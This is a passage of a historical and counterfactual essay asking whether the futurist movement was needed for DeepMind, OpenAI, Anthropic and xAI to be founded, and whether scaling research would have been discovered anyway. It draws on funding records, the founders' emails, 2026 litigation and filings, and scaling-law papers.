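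Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that "there was no plan B" for funding DeepMind, since nobody else was "crazy enough" to fund an AI company whose first product was more than ten years away. The nearest thing to an alternative was David Gammon, whom the biography calls an eccentric financier. Gammon said that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and that building it meant finding God's algorithm. He has no known connection to the Singularity Institute or the Extropians, so his case is some evidence that the money could have come from outside the movement, but not that it could have come from someone with ordinary commercial motives.

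No known evidence settles the question either way. There is no record of a firm offer from an ordinary investor, or of a settled plan to give up without Thiel. The absence of a plan B is still fairly strong evidence that DeepMind wouldn't have started in 2010 without him. It is weaker evidence that DeepMind wouldn't have started by 2012 or 2013, because the sum was small and Hassabis, at 34, could have stayed in research and tried again.

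### The investors who came later

The table lists DeepMind's best-known backers before its sale to Google. The sums for the third round come from tianpan.co, which contains at least one error in converting pounds to dollars, so they may not be exact.

| Investor | Investment | Known ties to the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel and Founders Fund | £1.4 million in 2010; $9.2 million in the third round | Thiel funded the Singularity Institute and helped to set up the Summit |
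| Jaan Tallinn | Second and third rounds, for about 1% of the company | Close; Yudkowsky's writing had made him worry about AI |
| Elon Musk | $5 million, after meeting Hassabis in about 2012 | Indirect, through Thiel's fund |
| Horizons Ventures, for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing | $13.6 million in the third round | None known |

People often name Tallinn alongside Thiel as an original funder. Tallinn says he took no part in the first round, so DeepMind would have started without him.

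DeepMind's founding led to Musk's investment. Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised and later visited SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had no answer and soon invested $5 million, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). The conversation took place about two years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so the book can't have started Musk's fear of AI, though it may well have strengthened it.

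Founders Fund, meanwhile, was becoming reluctant to invest more. Nosek was still enthusiastic, but as the sums grew, his partners kept asking what the product was. Hassabis found the question maddening because he thought AGI would transform every product. DeepMind sought $65 million in its third round. Founders Fund agreed to lead the round but pulled out at the last minute. Thiel had made the economic case for the Singularity, but he considered price like any other investor. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he had decided by late 2012 that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream.

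Solina Chau, who ran Horizons, filled part of the gap. DeepMind had originally offered her $2.5 million of the round, but she had wanted more. The round closed at just over $25 million, more than half of it from her. So within about three years of the founding, an investor from outside the movement was willing to put in several times what Thiel had invested at the start. This is good evidence that DeepMind no longer needed futurist money by then. But Chau was buying into a company with a team of researchers and several years' work behind it, so it is much less clear that she would have backed three men with an idea in 2010.

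### What Google wanted

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent. Metz and colleagues trace his change of mind to an auction in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students had just shown that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy, and the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton invited other bids. DeepMind dropped out early, then Microsoft, and the three men went to Google for $44 million. Hassabis saw that he couldn't compete for researchers at those prices. By the end of the year both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind.

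Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, or £400 million. Google's negotiator had started by valuing DeepMind's 30 to 40 core researchers at roughly $10 million each, or $300 million to $400 million in total, and Suleyman and Hassabis negotiated a higher price. The final price was about $16 million to $22 million per core researcher. Google had already paid nearly $15 million each for Hinton and his students, who came with no plan to build AGI. We therefore can't tell from the price whether Google was paying for a mission or for scarce specialists.

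Larry Page, Google's chief executive, seems to have wanted both. He had seen DeepMind's program learn to play old Atari games from only the screen image and the score. In results DeepMind published in December 2013, a single design learned seven games, beat all earlier methods on six, and beat expert human players on three. Page appealed to the mission when he spoke with Hassabis, arguing that Hassabis could either spend most of his career building up the computers he needed or use the ones Google already had.

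Page's views on AI were at least as futurist as anything on record from Hassabis. He told Musk that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and he called Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Page's father had been an academic who worked on early AI, and Mallaby gives this as the reason for Google's interest. It is unclear from the record whether Page's beliefs came from his father's field or from Silicon Valley in the 1990s. In the first case, he would have held much the same views without the techno-utopian movement, but in the second, he might have been a less eager buyer of DeepMind without it.

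Facebook is the better candidate for a buyer with commercial motives. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a larger payout than Google did but failed to buy the company, and accounts differ on why. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house and tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those as about AI, and Hassabis lost interest. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook wouldn't accept the founders' conditions that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Both accounts may be true. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, with Nosek's help, but he didn't have enough computers, and losing the company to Google became one of his reasons for starting OpenAI.

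The founders' decision to sell to Google is the best evidence in the record against the idea that they were motivated by money. They gave up a larger payout to sell to someone who shared their view of AGI and accepted their conditions, and people tend not to give up money for beliefs they only pretend to hold. The decision is still consistent with ambition, because Google's computers also gave Hassabis the best chance of reaching AGI first. The ethics board, one of the founders' conditions, first met in August 2015 and, according to tianpan.co, never met again.

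After 2014, the movement's money hardly mattered to DeepMind. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years, more than 4,000 times Thiel's first investment.

### Putting the links together

Every link in this chain looks at least partly replaceable, but DeepMind needed all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the movement there was a 60% chance that Hassabis would still have settled on an AGI company, a 40% chance that he would then have found a first investor by the end of 2012, and an 80% chance that a large company would later have taken over the bills. The chance of all three is

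0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 19%.

Given these numbers, the founding claim is probably true of DeepMind, even though the movement was not indispensable at any single point. The estimate is probably a little too low, because the links are likely to depend on one another. If Hassabis had been stubborn enough to choose AGI without Legg, he would also have tried harder to find money.

The answer depends on the deadline. Investors and technology companies were much keener on neural networks after the 2012 auction. If we give Hassabis until 2015 to find his first investor and raise the middle figure to 80%, the chance of a company like DeepMind doubles to 38%. Most of the difficulty came from the two or three years when almost nobody outside the movement would pay for this kind of research, which is a short delay by the standards of the strong claim.

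The calculation also covers only Hassabis's company. Google had hired Hinton and his students before it bought DeepMind. It would still have had them, its computers and its advertising income if Hassabis had gone back to making games.

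## The founding records of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

By the spring of 2015, Google owned DeepMind, and the future founders of OpenAI were emailing one another about starting a competitor. Their emails date from the months before the company existed, which makes them better evidence of motive than what DeepMind's founders remembered years later. The emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business without his knowledge.

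Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He lost on 18 May. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict. According to the Miami Herald, she thought there was substantial evidence for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial showed the "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires who steer AI. But because the jury decided the case on timing, it didn't have to decide whether ambition, fear or ideology led anyone to found OpenAI.

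### Altman's case for going first

Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in February 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology and thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI (the institute Yudkowsky founded), and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

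Altman had encountered the movement's ideas, and some of its people, before he founded an AI company. This makes his later remark that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision more believable, but it doesn't make him a transhumanist in 2015. He wrote that fitter machines might replace us and that we should fight this, which is close to the opposite of Torres's "posthuman eschatology". He didn't describe a merger of people and machines as probably our best case until December 2017, in *The Merge*.

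By May 2015 Altman had an alternative to regulation. He wrote to Musk on the 25th that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI"; the line is among the trial exhibits listed by Tech Emails, a website that collects such correspondence. In June he proposed a group of seven to ten people with the mission of creating "the first general AI". Musk agreed to the whole proposal, including the five overseers Altman suggested: Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

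Altman wanted a laboratory because he thought AI was coming regardless. If he had believed that AGI was a prospect only because of a small movement's enthusiasm, the sensible response to his fears would have been to calm the enthusiasts down. So one of the people who started the race privately denied something very close to the strong claim, before he had a company to defend.

Altman's opinion is worth less than it first appears. He was predicting what would happen without OpenAI, but the movement had already helped to found OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind, which Google owned. The premise that somebody would build AGI anyway also suited him, because he was writing to a rich man who feared Google, and it is much easier to justify building a dangerous technology if somebody else is sure to build it. That premise may even have come partly from the movement, in which case the belief that AGI was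 inevitable helped to make it inevitable. Bostrom's book is mostly about how to survive superintelligence, and a reader who accepts that it is coming can easily conclude that he should build it first.

### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk's emails about DeepMind are much less calm. On 19 February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind probably had more than a 10% chance of creating a "deep mind" within two to three years, though perhaps not more than 50%. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was probably thinking of Hassabis's hope that one secluded team would build superintelligence without competitors.

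Even if Musk's rivalry with Google over AGI was ordinary business rivalry, he had to think AGI was worth competing for. That belief was still unusual, and he had first discussed it seriously with Hassabis. In February 2016 DeepMind had a program that played Go very well and another that played Atari games, and few people in business thought either one threatened the balance of power in the world. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, a column published three days after OpenAI's launch, Lashinsky (2015) asked readers whether they feared that intelligent machines would dominate humankind, and answered "Me neither." Someone who agreed with Lashinsky would have seen little to worry about in DeepMind.

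Musk also wanted control of OpenAI. When the founders discussed a for-profit company in September 2017, Brockman understood that Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator. That afternoon, Musk threatened to stop funding them. In early 2018 he endorsed a plan to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and he left the board that February.

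Yet Musk had given millions to a non-profit in which he held no shares, and messages from Altman and from Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both men, indicate that he later turned down an offer of equity. He doesn't seem to have been mainly after money. The emails fit a man who feared AGI and thought he was the right person to be in charge of it. His wish for control also depended on his belief in AGI, since people have little reason to fight for control of a technology they expect to fail.

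### Brockman, Sutskever and the pay cut

Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, told Musk in November 2015 that he wanted a neutral group that would make the conversation about "humanity winning" instead of one company winning. That goal is compatible with longtermism but doesn't require it.

Sutskever, who came to OpenAI from Google, is more useful for testing the strong claim because he explained why he expected AGI. In July 2017 he wrote that the simplest ideas about AI, neural networks, had been right all along and had needed only modern hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, one overnight experiment could use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI by morning, given the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years. His reasons were technical, and someone who had never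 heard of the Extropians could have reached the same conclusion by watching neural networks improve.

Sutskever also knew the movement's arguments. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a critical essay from Slate Star Codex, a popular Rationalist blog, about the danger of giving away AI research. Sutskever's reply to his colleagues used the idea of a "hard takeoff", the futurists' name for a very rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist was using the movement's concepts to plan the company's policy. We can't tell from this whether he would have stayed at Google without those ideas.

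What the first researchers gave up is easier to measure. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk some figures:

- OpenAI's founding team earned $275,000 a year, plus a small stake in Y Combinator.
- Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.
- Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to recruit, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares.

Excluding the stake, Zaremba's salary was 22% of what Facebook had offered. That offer was never in writing, and Brockman was asking for advice on pay, so he had some reason to stress how well competitors paid. Even so, several people clearly took less money to join. They may have done so to save humanity from a bad AGI, but also to publish freely or work with Sutskever, which are common reasons for scientists to accept lower pay. The pay cuts are therefore good evidence that greed didn't motivate them,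 but only fair evidence that ideology did.

### A billion dollars on paper

OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, a figure that was Musk's idea. Brockman had been working with $100 million, and Musk replied in November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

OpenAI later put the donations it had received at about $130 million, or 13% of the $1 billion pledged. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to OPB. In an email that Tech Emails dates to February 2016, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, so Musk gave less than two-thirds of the $60 million requested.

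In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. This was nearly a quarter of all the money donors gave, so it mattered more than a comparison with the billion-dollar pledge suggests. It helped keep OpenAI going while the company had almost nothing to sell. Karnofsky joined the board as part of the deal. In September 2017, according to Zilis's notes of a conversation with Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea of a for-profit company and might have offered more money to prevent it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

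Even that would not have been enough to compete. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers. That is nearly twice what OpenAI's donors gave in all its years as a charity. The founders briefly considered selling a digital currency. In December 2018 Musk told them they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that they had a 0% chance of mattering without a dramatic change.

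OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. Its first outside investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A year earlier, Zilis had reported that four or five large companies were interested, apparently just for access to the technology.

So by 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, ordinary companies and investors were willing to fund a laboratory that was openly pursuing AGI. This counts against any version of the strong claim in which only believers ever fund such work. It is weaker evidence about who would have founded such a laboratory, because fear of AGI and $130 million in gifts had already brought together the team Microsoft invested in.

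### Words for recruits, reporters and courts

OpenAI's founding statement was meant to recruit people, so it can't be taken as a reliable record of what its founders privately thought. Three days before the launch, Musk reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In their drafts, both men warned that the pay would be low and said they hoped the best people in the field would care more about the goal. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Two years later, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

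Musk's clearest explanation of why they founded OpenAI was that they wanted to keep AI out of the control of any one company or person. This explanation has a similar weakness, because he wrote it in April 2016 in reply to questions from a New York Times columnist.

The lawsuit also distorts the record. Musk's lawyers looked for messages about charity and broken promises, and OpenAI's looked for messages in which Musk wanted profit and control. A selection that OpenAI published during the dispute begins in November 2015, when Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. Neither side had any reason to prove that the founders were transhumanists, so the exhibits are bound to contain a lot about money and power, and the near absence of talk about digital minds or settling space means very little.

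Embarrassing admissions deserve more trust, such as one that Brockman and Sutskever made to Musk and Altman in September 2017. They said they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They then asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They couldn't tell after working with him for almost two years, so historians are unlikely to be able to tell from his speeches.

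Even so, if the mission persuaded researchers to turn down Facebook and Google, it was more than an excuse, whether or not Altman believed it. Researchers heard that AGI might come soon, that it should benefit everybody, and that no single company should own it. Any idealistic scientist could agree with the last two ideas. The first was unusual in 2015, and the founders had taken it from both the futurist movement and deep learning.

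### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Seven people who left OpenAI, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, also gives safety as the reason. People who leave a company over a personal conflict often say they left on principle, so the conflict may have mattered more than the founders remember.

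Anthropic's ties to Effective Altruism were close. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many were also Effective Altruists. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term. But by then Bankman-Fried, who had backed Anthropic, was in prison for fraud, so the company had good reason to distance itself from his movement.

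Believers also supplied a much larger share of the early money than they had at OpenAI.

| Date | Company | Money | Source | Known ties to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | OpenAI | About $130 million in gifts, out of $1 billion pledged | Musk, Open Philanthropy and others | Close for some donors |
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Microsoft | None known |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | A round led by Tallinn | Close |
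| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | A round led by Bankman-Fried | Close |

Moskovitz joined Tallinn's round in 2021. So did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whose investment shows that the company could interest at least one rich person from outside the movement. The $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies made up 71% of what Anthropic raised in those two rounds. An ordinary investor might have provided the money instead, as Microsoft had done for OpenAI. But Microsoft gained a large customer for its computers from that deal, while Anthropic in early 2022 had no product on sale and a staff who weren't sure they wanted one.

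Singh's *Anthropic* describes the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude. Some employees feared that releasing it would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Dario Amodei shared this fear enough to hold Claude back. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first. Holding Claude back went against Anthropic's interest, and Johnston looked for the same kind of evidence in China's arms control policy. Amodei couldn't have known how much he would lose by waiting, but a founder who used safety only as a slogan would probably have released Claude.

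We can learn less about Anthropic's beliefs from its legal documents. Willison (2026) quotes its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to the "long-term benefit of humanity". The change is weak evidence of longtermism because the new phrase is common in charity and business. The founders also didn't use it in 2021, when their wording would be the best evidence of why they started the company.

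The later wording is also in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. American law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors. On its page for the offering, Anthropic quotes a letter in which its founders look forward to faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, all of which people can want without holding futurist beliefs.

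Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the Rationalist community, thinks that Anthropic toned down its beliefs for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If he is right, a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety now tells investors that it must move fast because of competition. Neither this filing nor OpenAI's 2015 document is a good guide to what the founders believed, since OpenAI played up its mission to attract researchers and Anthropic had shareholders to reassure.

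Anthropic fits the founding claim best of the four companies. Without the movement, its seven founders would have had less reason to leave OpenAI, fewer colleagues willing to follow them, and far less money in 2022. Most would presumably have stayed at OpenAI and kept building AI there.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown AI's commercial potential. That July, Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and racing each other to build a superintelligence that wouldn't. Musk's grievance against OpenAI was at least as evident as his fear of AI. In October 2022 he had texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion after he had provided most of its early funding, and called it a "bait and switch".

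By 2023 Musk hardly needed Bostrom to interest him in AI. He was rich, ran a car company, owned a social network and had a grudge against OpenAI. He had already wanted a major expansion of Tesla's AI work in 2018. Without Bostrom, he might not have called his work a race to superintelligence, but he would very probably still have built large AI models.

### If each company was a reaction to the last

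These records seem to support a simple argument for the strong claim. If DeepMind probably depended on the futurist movement, and each later company depended on an earlier one, then none of the four would exist without the movement.

This argument is fairly good for those particular companies. Its weakest step is from DeepMind to OpenAI. Altman named Google in his email, not DeepMind, and Google would have been strong in AI without DeepMind. But Musk's early messages are nearly all about DeepMind, and he probably would not have promised to cover a billion dollars to counter a company that merely had good image recognition.

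It fails as an argument about the race, because one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. Philosophers illustrate this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked, but without the boulder he would have walked on unharmed. Similarly, OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind, and once DeepMind existed, today's race might not have happened without OpenAI. If neither company had existed, others could still have ended up in a race.

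The chain also shows how readily rich people and companies respond to one another, and this matters whoever goes first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that five other organisations could have started an AGI programme by now, each with an independent 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least two do, which would make a race, is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 47%.

Now suppose the companies also react to each other. If exactly one starts, each of the other four has a 50% chance of following. The chance that at least one follows is then 94%, which raises the chance of a race to about 81%. The stronger these reactions are, the less the race depends on which company starts first.

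A chain of reactions still needs some organisation to start first, though. If each organisation has only a 5% chance of starting on its own, the chance of a race is about 2% without reactions and 21% with them. The chain argument therefore depends on the assumption that hardly anybody outside the movement would have made the first move.

The founders' emails contain some evidence about whether rivalry alone would have started a race to AGI in 2015. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's older AI group, had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. Six months later Karpathy reckoned that Google produced about a third of all research in the field. The two companies plainly had the means to pursue AGI, but there is less evidence that they wanted to build it. In the spring of 2016 Zuckerberg, whose laboratory was among the best in the world,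 dismissed Musk's fears and said that machines would always be subservient unless people really messed something up. Facebook had the researchers, the money and a rival in Google, yet for years it didn't announce a race to AGI, even with DeepMind and OpenAI to react to. This counts against the view that rivalry alone would have been enough.

By 2022, however, several organisations were close enough to releasing a chatbot that removing any one of them would probably have changed the start of the race by a year or two at most. Anthropic kept Claude private to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI set one off within months. Google had also kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public.

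## Whether the technology would have been found anyway

Today's chatbots grew out of about ten years of published research on neural networks. If the strong claim is true, people outside the futurist movement shouldn't have been close to finding the key methods themselves.

### From graphics chips to pretrained models

Histories of modern deep learning usually start with the ImageNet competition of October 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained it on two gaming graphics cards that had launched at $500 each, according to Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Buying hardware at that price did not require funding from a billionaire who believed in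 the Singularity.

Word embeddings, which came next, turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Sequence models used these lists to read one sentence and write another, such as its translation, but they handled one word at a time and so made poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once. The transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the words of a training text together and calculate how much each word matters to the others. Researchers then began to pretrain models on large amounts of ordinary text before adapting them to particular tasks.

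| Best-known version | Team and aim | Nearest rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | University of Toronto; recognising images | A Swiss AI institute, whose network won a traffic-sign contest in August 2011 | Rival 14 months earlier |
| word2vec (embeddings), January 2013 | Google; language tasks | Stanford's GloVe, October 2014 | Rival 21 months later |
| Sequence-to-sequence model, September 2014 | Google; translation | University of Montreal, June 2014 | Rival 3 months earlier |
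| Transformer, June 2017 | Google; translation | Facebook, May 2017, with a different fast design | Rival 1 month earlier |
| GPT (pretraining), June 2018 | OpenAI; AGI | ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, February 2018 | Rival 4 months earlier |

GPT is the only one of the five that came from a company founded to build AGI, but others were developing similar methods. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard, who taught deep learning to ordinary programmers, and Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland, published one called ULMFiT. That same month, Google published a transformer that writes text one word after another, which is GPT's basic design. ELMo also came before GPT. Google's BERT followed GPT in October, but it isn't fully independent because its designers had read OpenAI's paper.

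Facebook's system solved the same speed problem as the transformer in another way, but no other group is known to have been close to publishing Google's design. This hardly matters for the strong claim, because Google developed the transformer for translation and would still have done so if there had been no Extropians.

Google's early interest in neural networks also had ordinary origins. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the engineer Jeff Dean had been passionate about them since he was a student. Brin let him do what he wanted, and was mildly pleased to hear that the networks could tell cats from dogs. Google was soon using them for part of its search engine's work.

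Sutskever is the main link between these steps and the later race, since he worked on both AlexNet and Google's sequence model. But in both cases a rival had already published similar work.

### Two studies of scale

Scaling is a better test, because OpenAI is famous for it. Researchers had long believed that larger networks trained on more data do better. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how much better. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they trained a leading design on larger and larger slices of the data, and searched for the model size that did best on each slice. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time, spread over many machines.

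In all four fields the error followed a power law,

ε(m) = αm<sup>β</sup>,

where *m* is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by 4.4%. Existing theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, which would have meant a cut of at least 29%. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

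Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar work at OpenAI 25 months later. They studied only language, mostly with transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that loss, their measure of error, followed separate power laws for the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They calculated that with ten times the computing power, a company should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data.

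The two studies differ greatly on how much more text a company needs to train a model eight times larger. In Baidu's results for word models, the best model size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so the company needs about 20 times as much text. In OpenAI's results, it needs only about five times as much. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much, while Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data." DeepMind found in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to model size, which means eight times as much text. OpenAI had therefore overstated the case for size, but its results gave companies a much clearer reason than Baidu's to build very large models.

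Knowing that scaling worked was evidently not enough to make a company pay for it. Hestness and colleagues wanted to find "the most valuable product improvements" and offered scaling as a lower-risk complement to waiting for a clever idea. But Baidu didn't announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021, four years after their paper, whereas OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after its own scaling paper.

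The two discoveries weren't independent, however. Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and 2015 on a speech recognition system whose error also fell as a power law when the team added data. Hestness and colleagues cite that result and reuse the system as one of their test cases. By 2020 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he guided Kaplan and colleagues' project throughout. Two researchers from the Baidu study, Heewoo Jun and Sharan Narang, also moved to other labs. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) cites a later OpenAI scaling paper that Jun co-wrote and a Google one that Narang co-wrote.

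So Amodei may have brought the idea from Baidu to OpenAI. If he did, it came out of a commercial speech recognition project. The laboratory's head, Andrew Ng, was well known for comparing fear of evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

A group at MIT is a better example of independent discovery. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that predicts a model's error from both its size and the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues note that it makes similar predictions to theirs and came out after they had finished their work. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), treats the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work, so the MIT group was independent of OpenAI but not of Baidu. Without OpenAI, the basic finding would still have been public by the end of 2019.

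The movement had ties to OpenAI's study but did not fund the discovery, as far as the available records show. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy for comments or discussions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a later theoretical paper, acknowledges partial funding from Open Philanthropy, but the laws had been published a year earlier.

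### GPT-3 as a bet

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. It could pick up a new task from a few examples typed into it, which earlier models did poorly. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing, including experiments and failures, cost $49 million, though the second figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

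Branwen's essay makes the best technical argument for the founding claim. He writes that Google and DeepMind had the chips, the money and the researchers, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Google Brain was too practical to gamble on such an expensive idea. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithms one at a time, roughly as if rebuilding a brain part by part. Only OpenAI believed that a simple network would become intelligent if it were made big enough. Sutskever had similarly said that the ideas already existed and that, besides data and computing power, only conviction was missing. If this is right, the bet on scale needed a company whose founders believed in AGI, and the movement had helped to create one.

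The scaling laws lend the argument some support. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times as much computing power. The laws don't predict whether that would make models better at useful tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues left the question open. A manager who wanted a better translation service could reasonably have refused to pay for the extra computing power. Rethink Priorities also concludes that Google and DeepMind were held up because they didn't realise how useful such models would be, since everything else they needed was well within reach.

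But someone can believe in scale without believing in AGI, let alone in a posthuman future. DeepMind preferred to look for algorithms even though it had Legg, the founder with the closest ties to the movement. In 2017 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was talking at Google about models with a trillion parameters. That January he and his colleagues had described a network with up to 137 billion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for each word. So futurist beliefs didn't reliably lead to a bet on scale, and at least one person at Google, an advertising company, wanted to make that bet.

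David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models, says in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. He was afraid that Shazeer would win, because Google had the inventors and far more computers. He learned why Google had been slow when he worked there. Researchers at Google Brain used credits to bid for chips, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. If Google had given Shazeer half its chips, Luan thinks, "they would have destroyed us." His account attributes Google's failure to how it allocated chips, which a new manager could have changed quickly.

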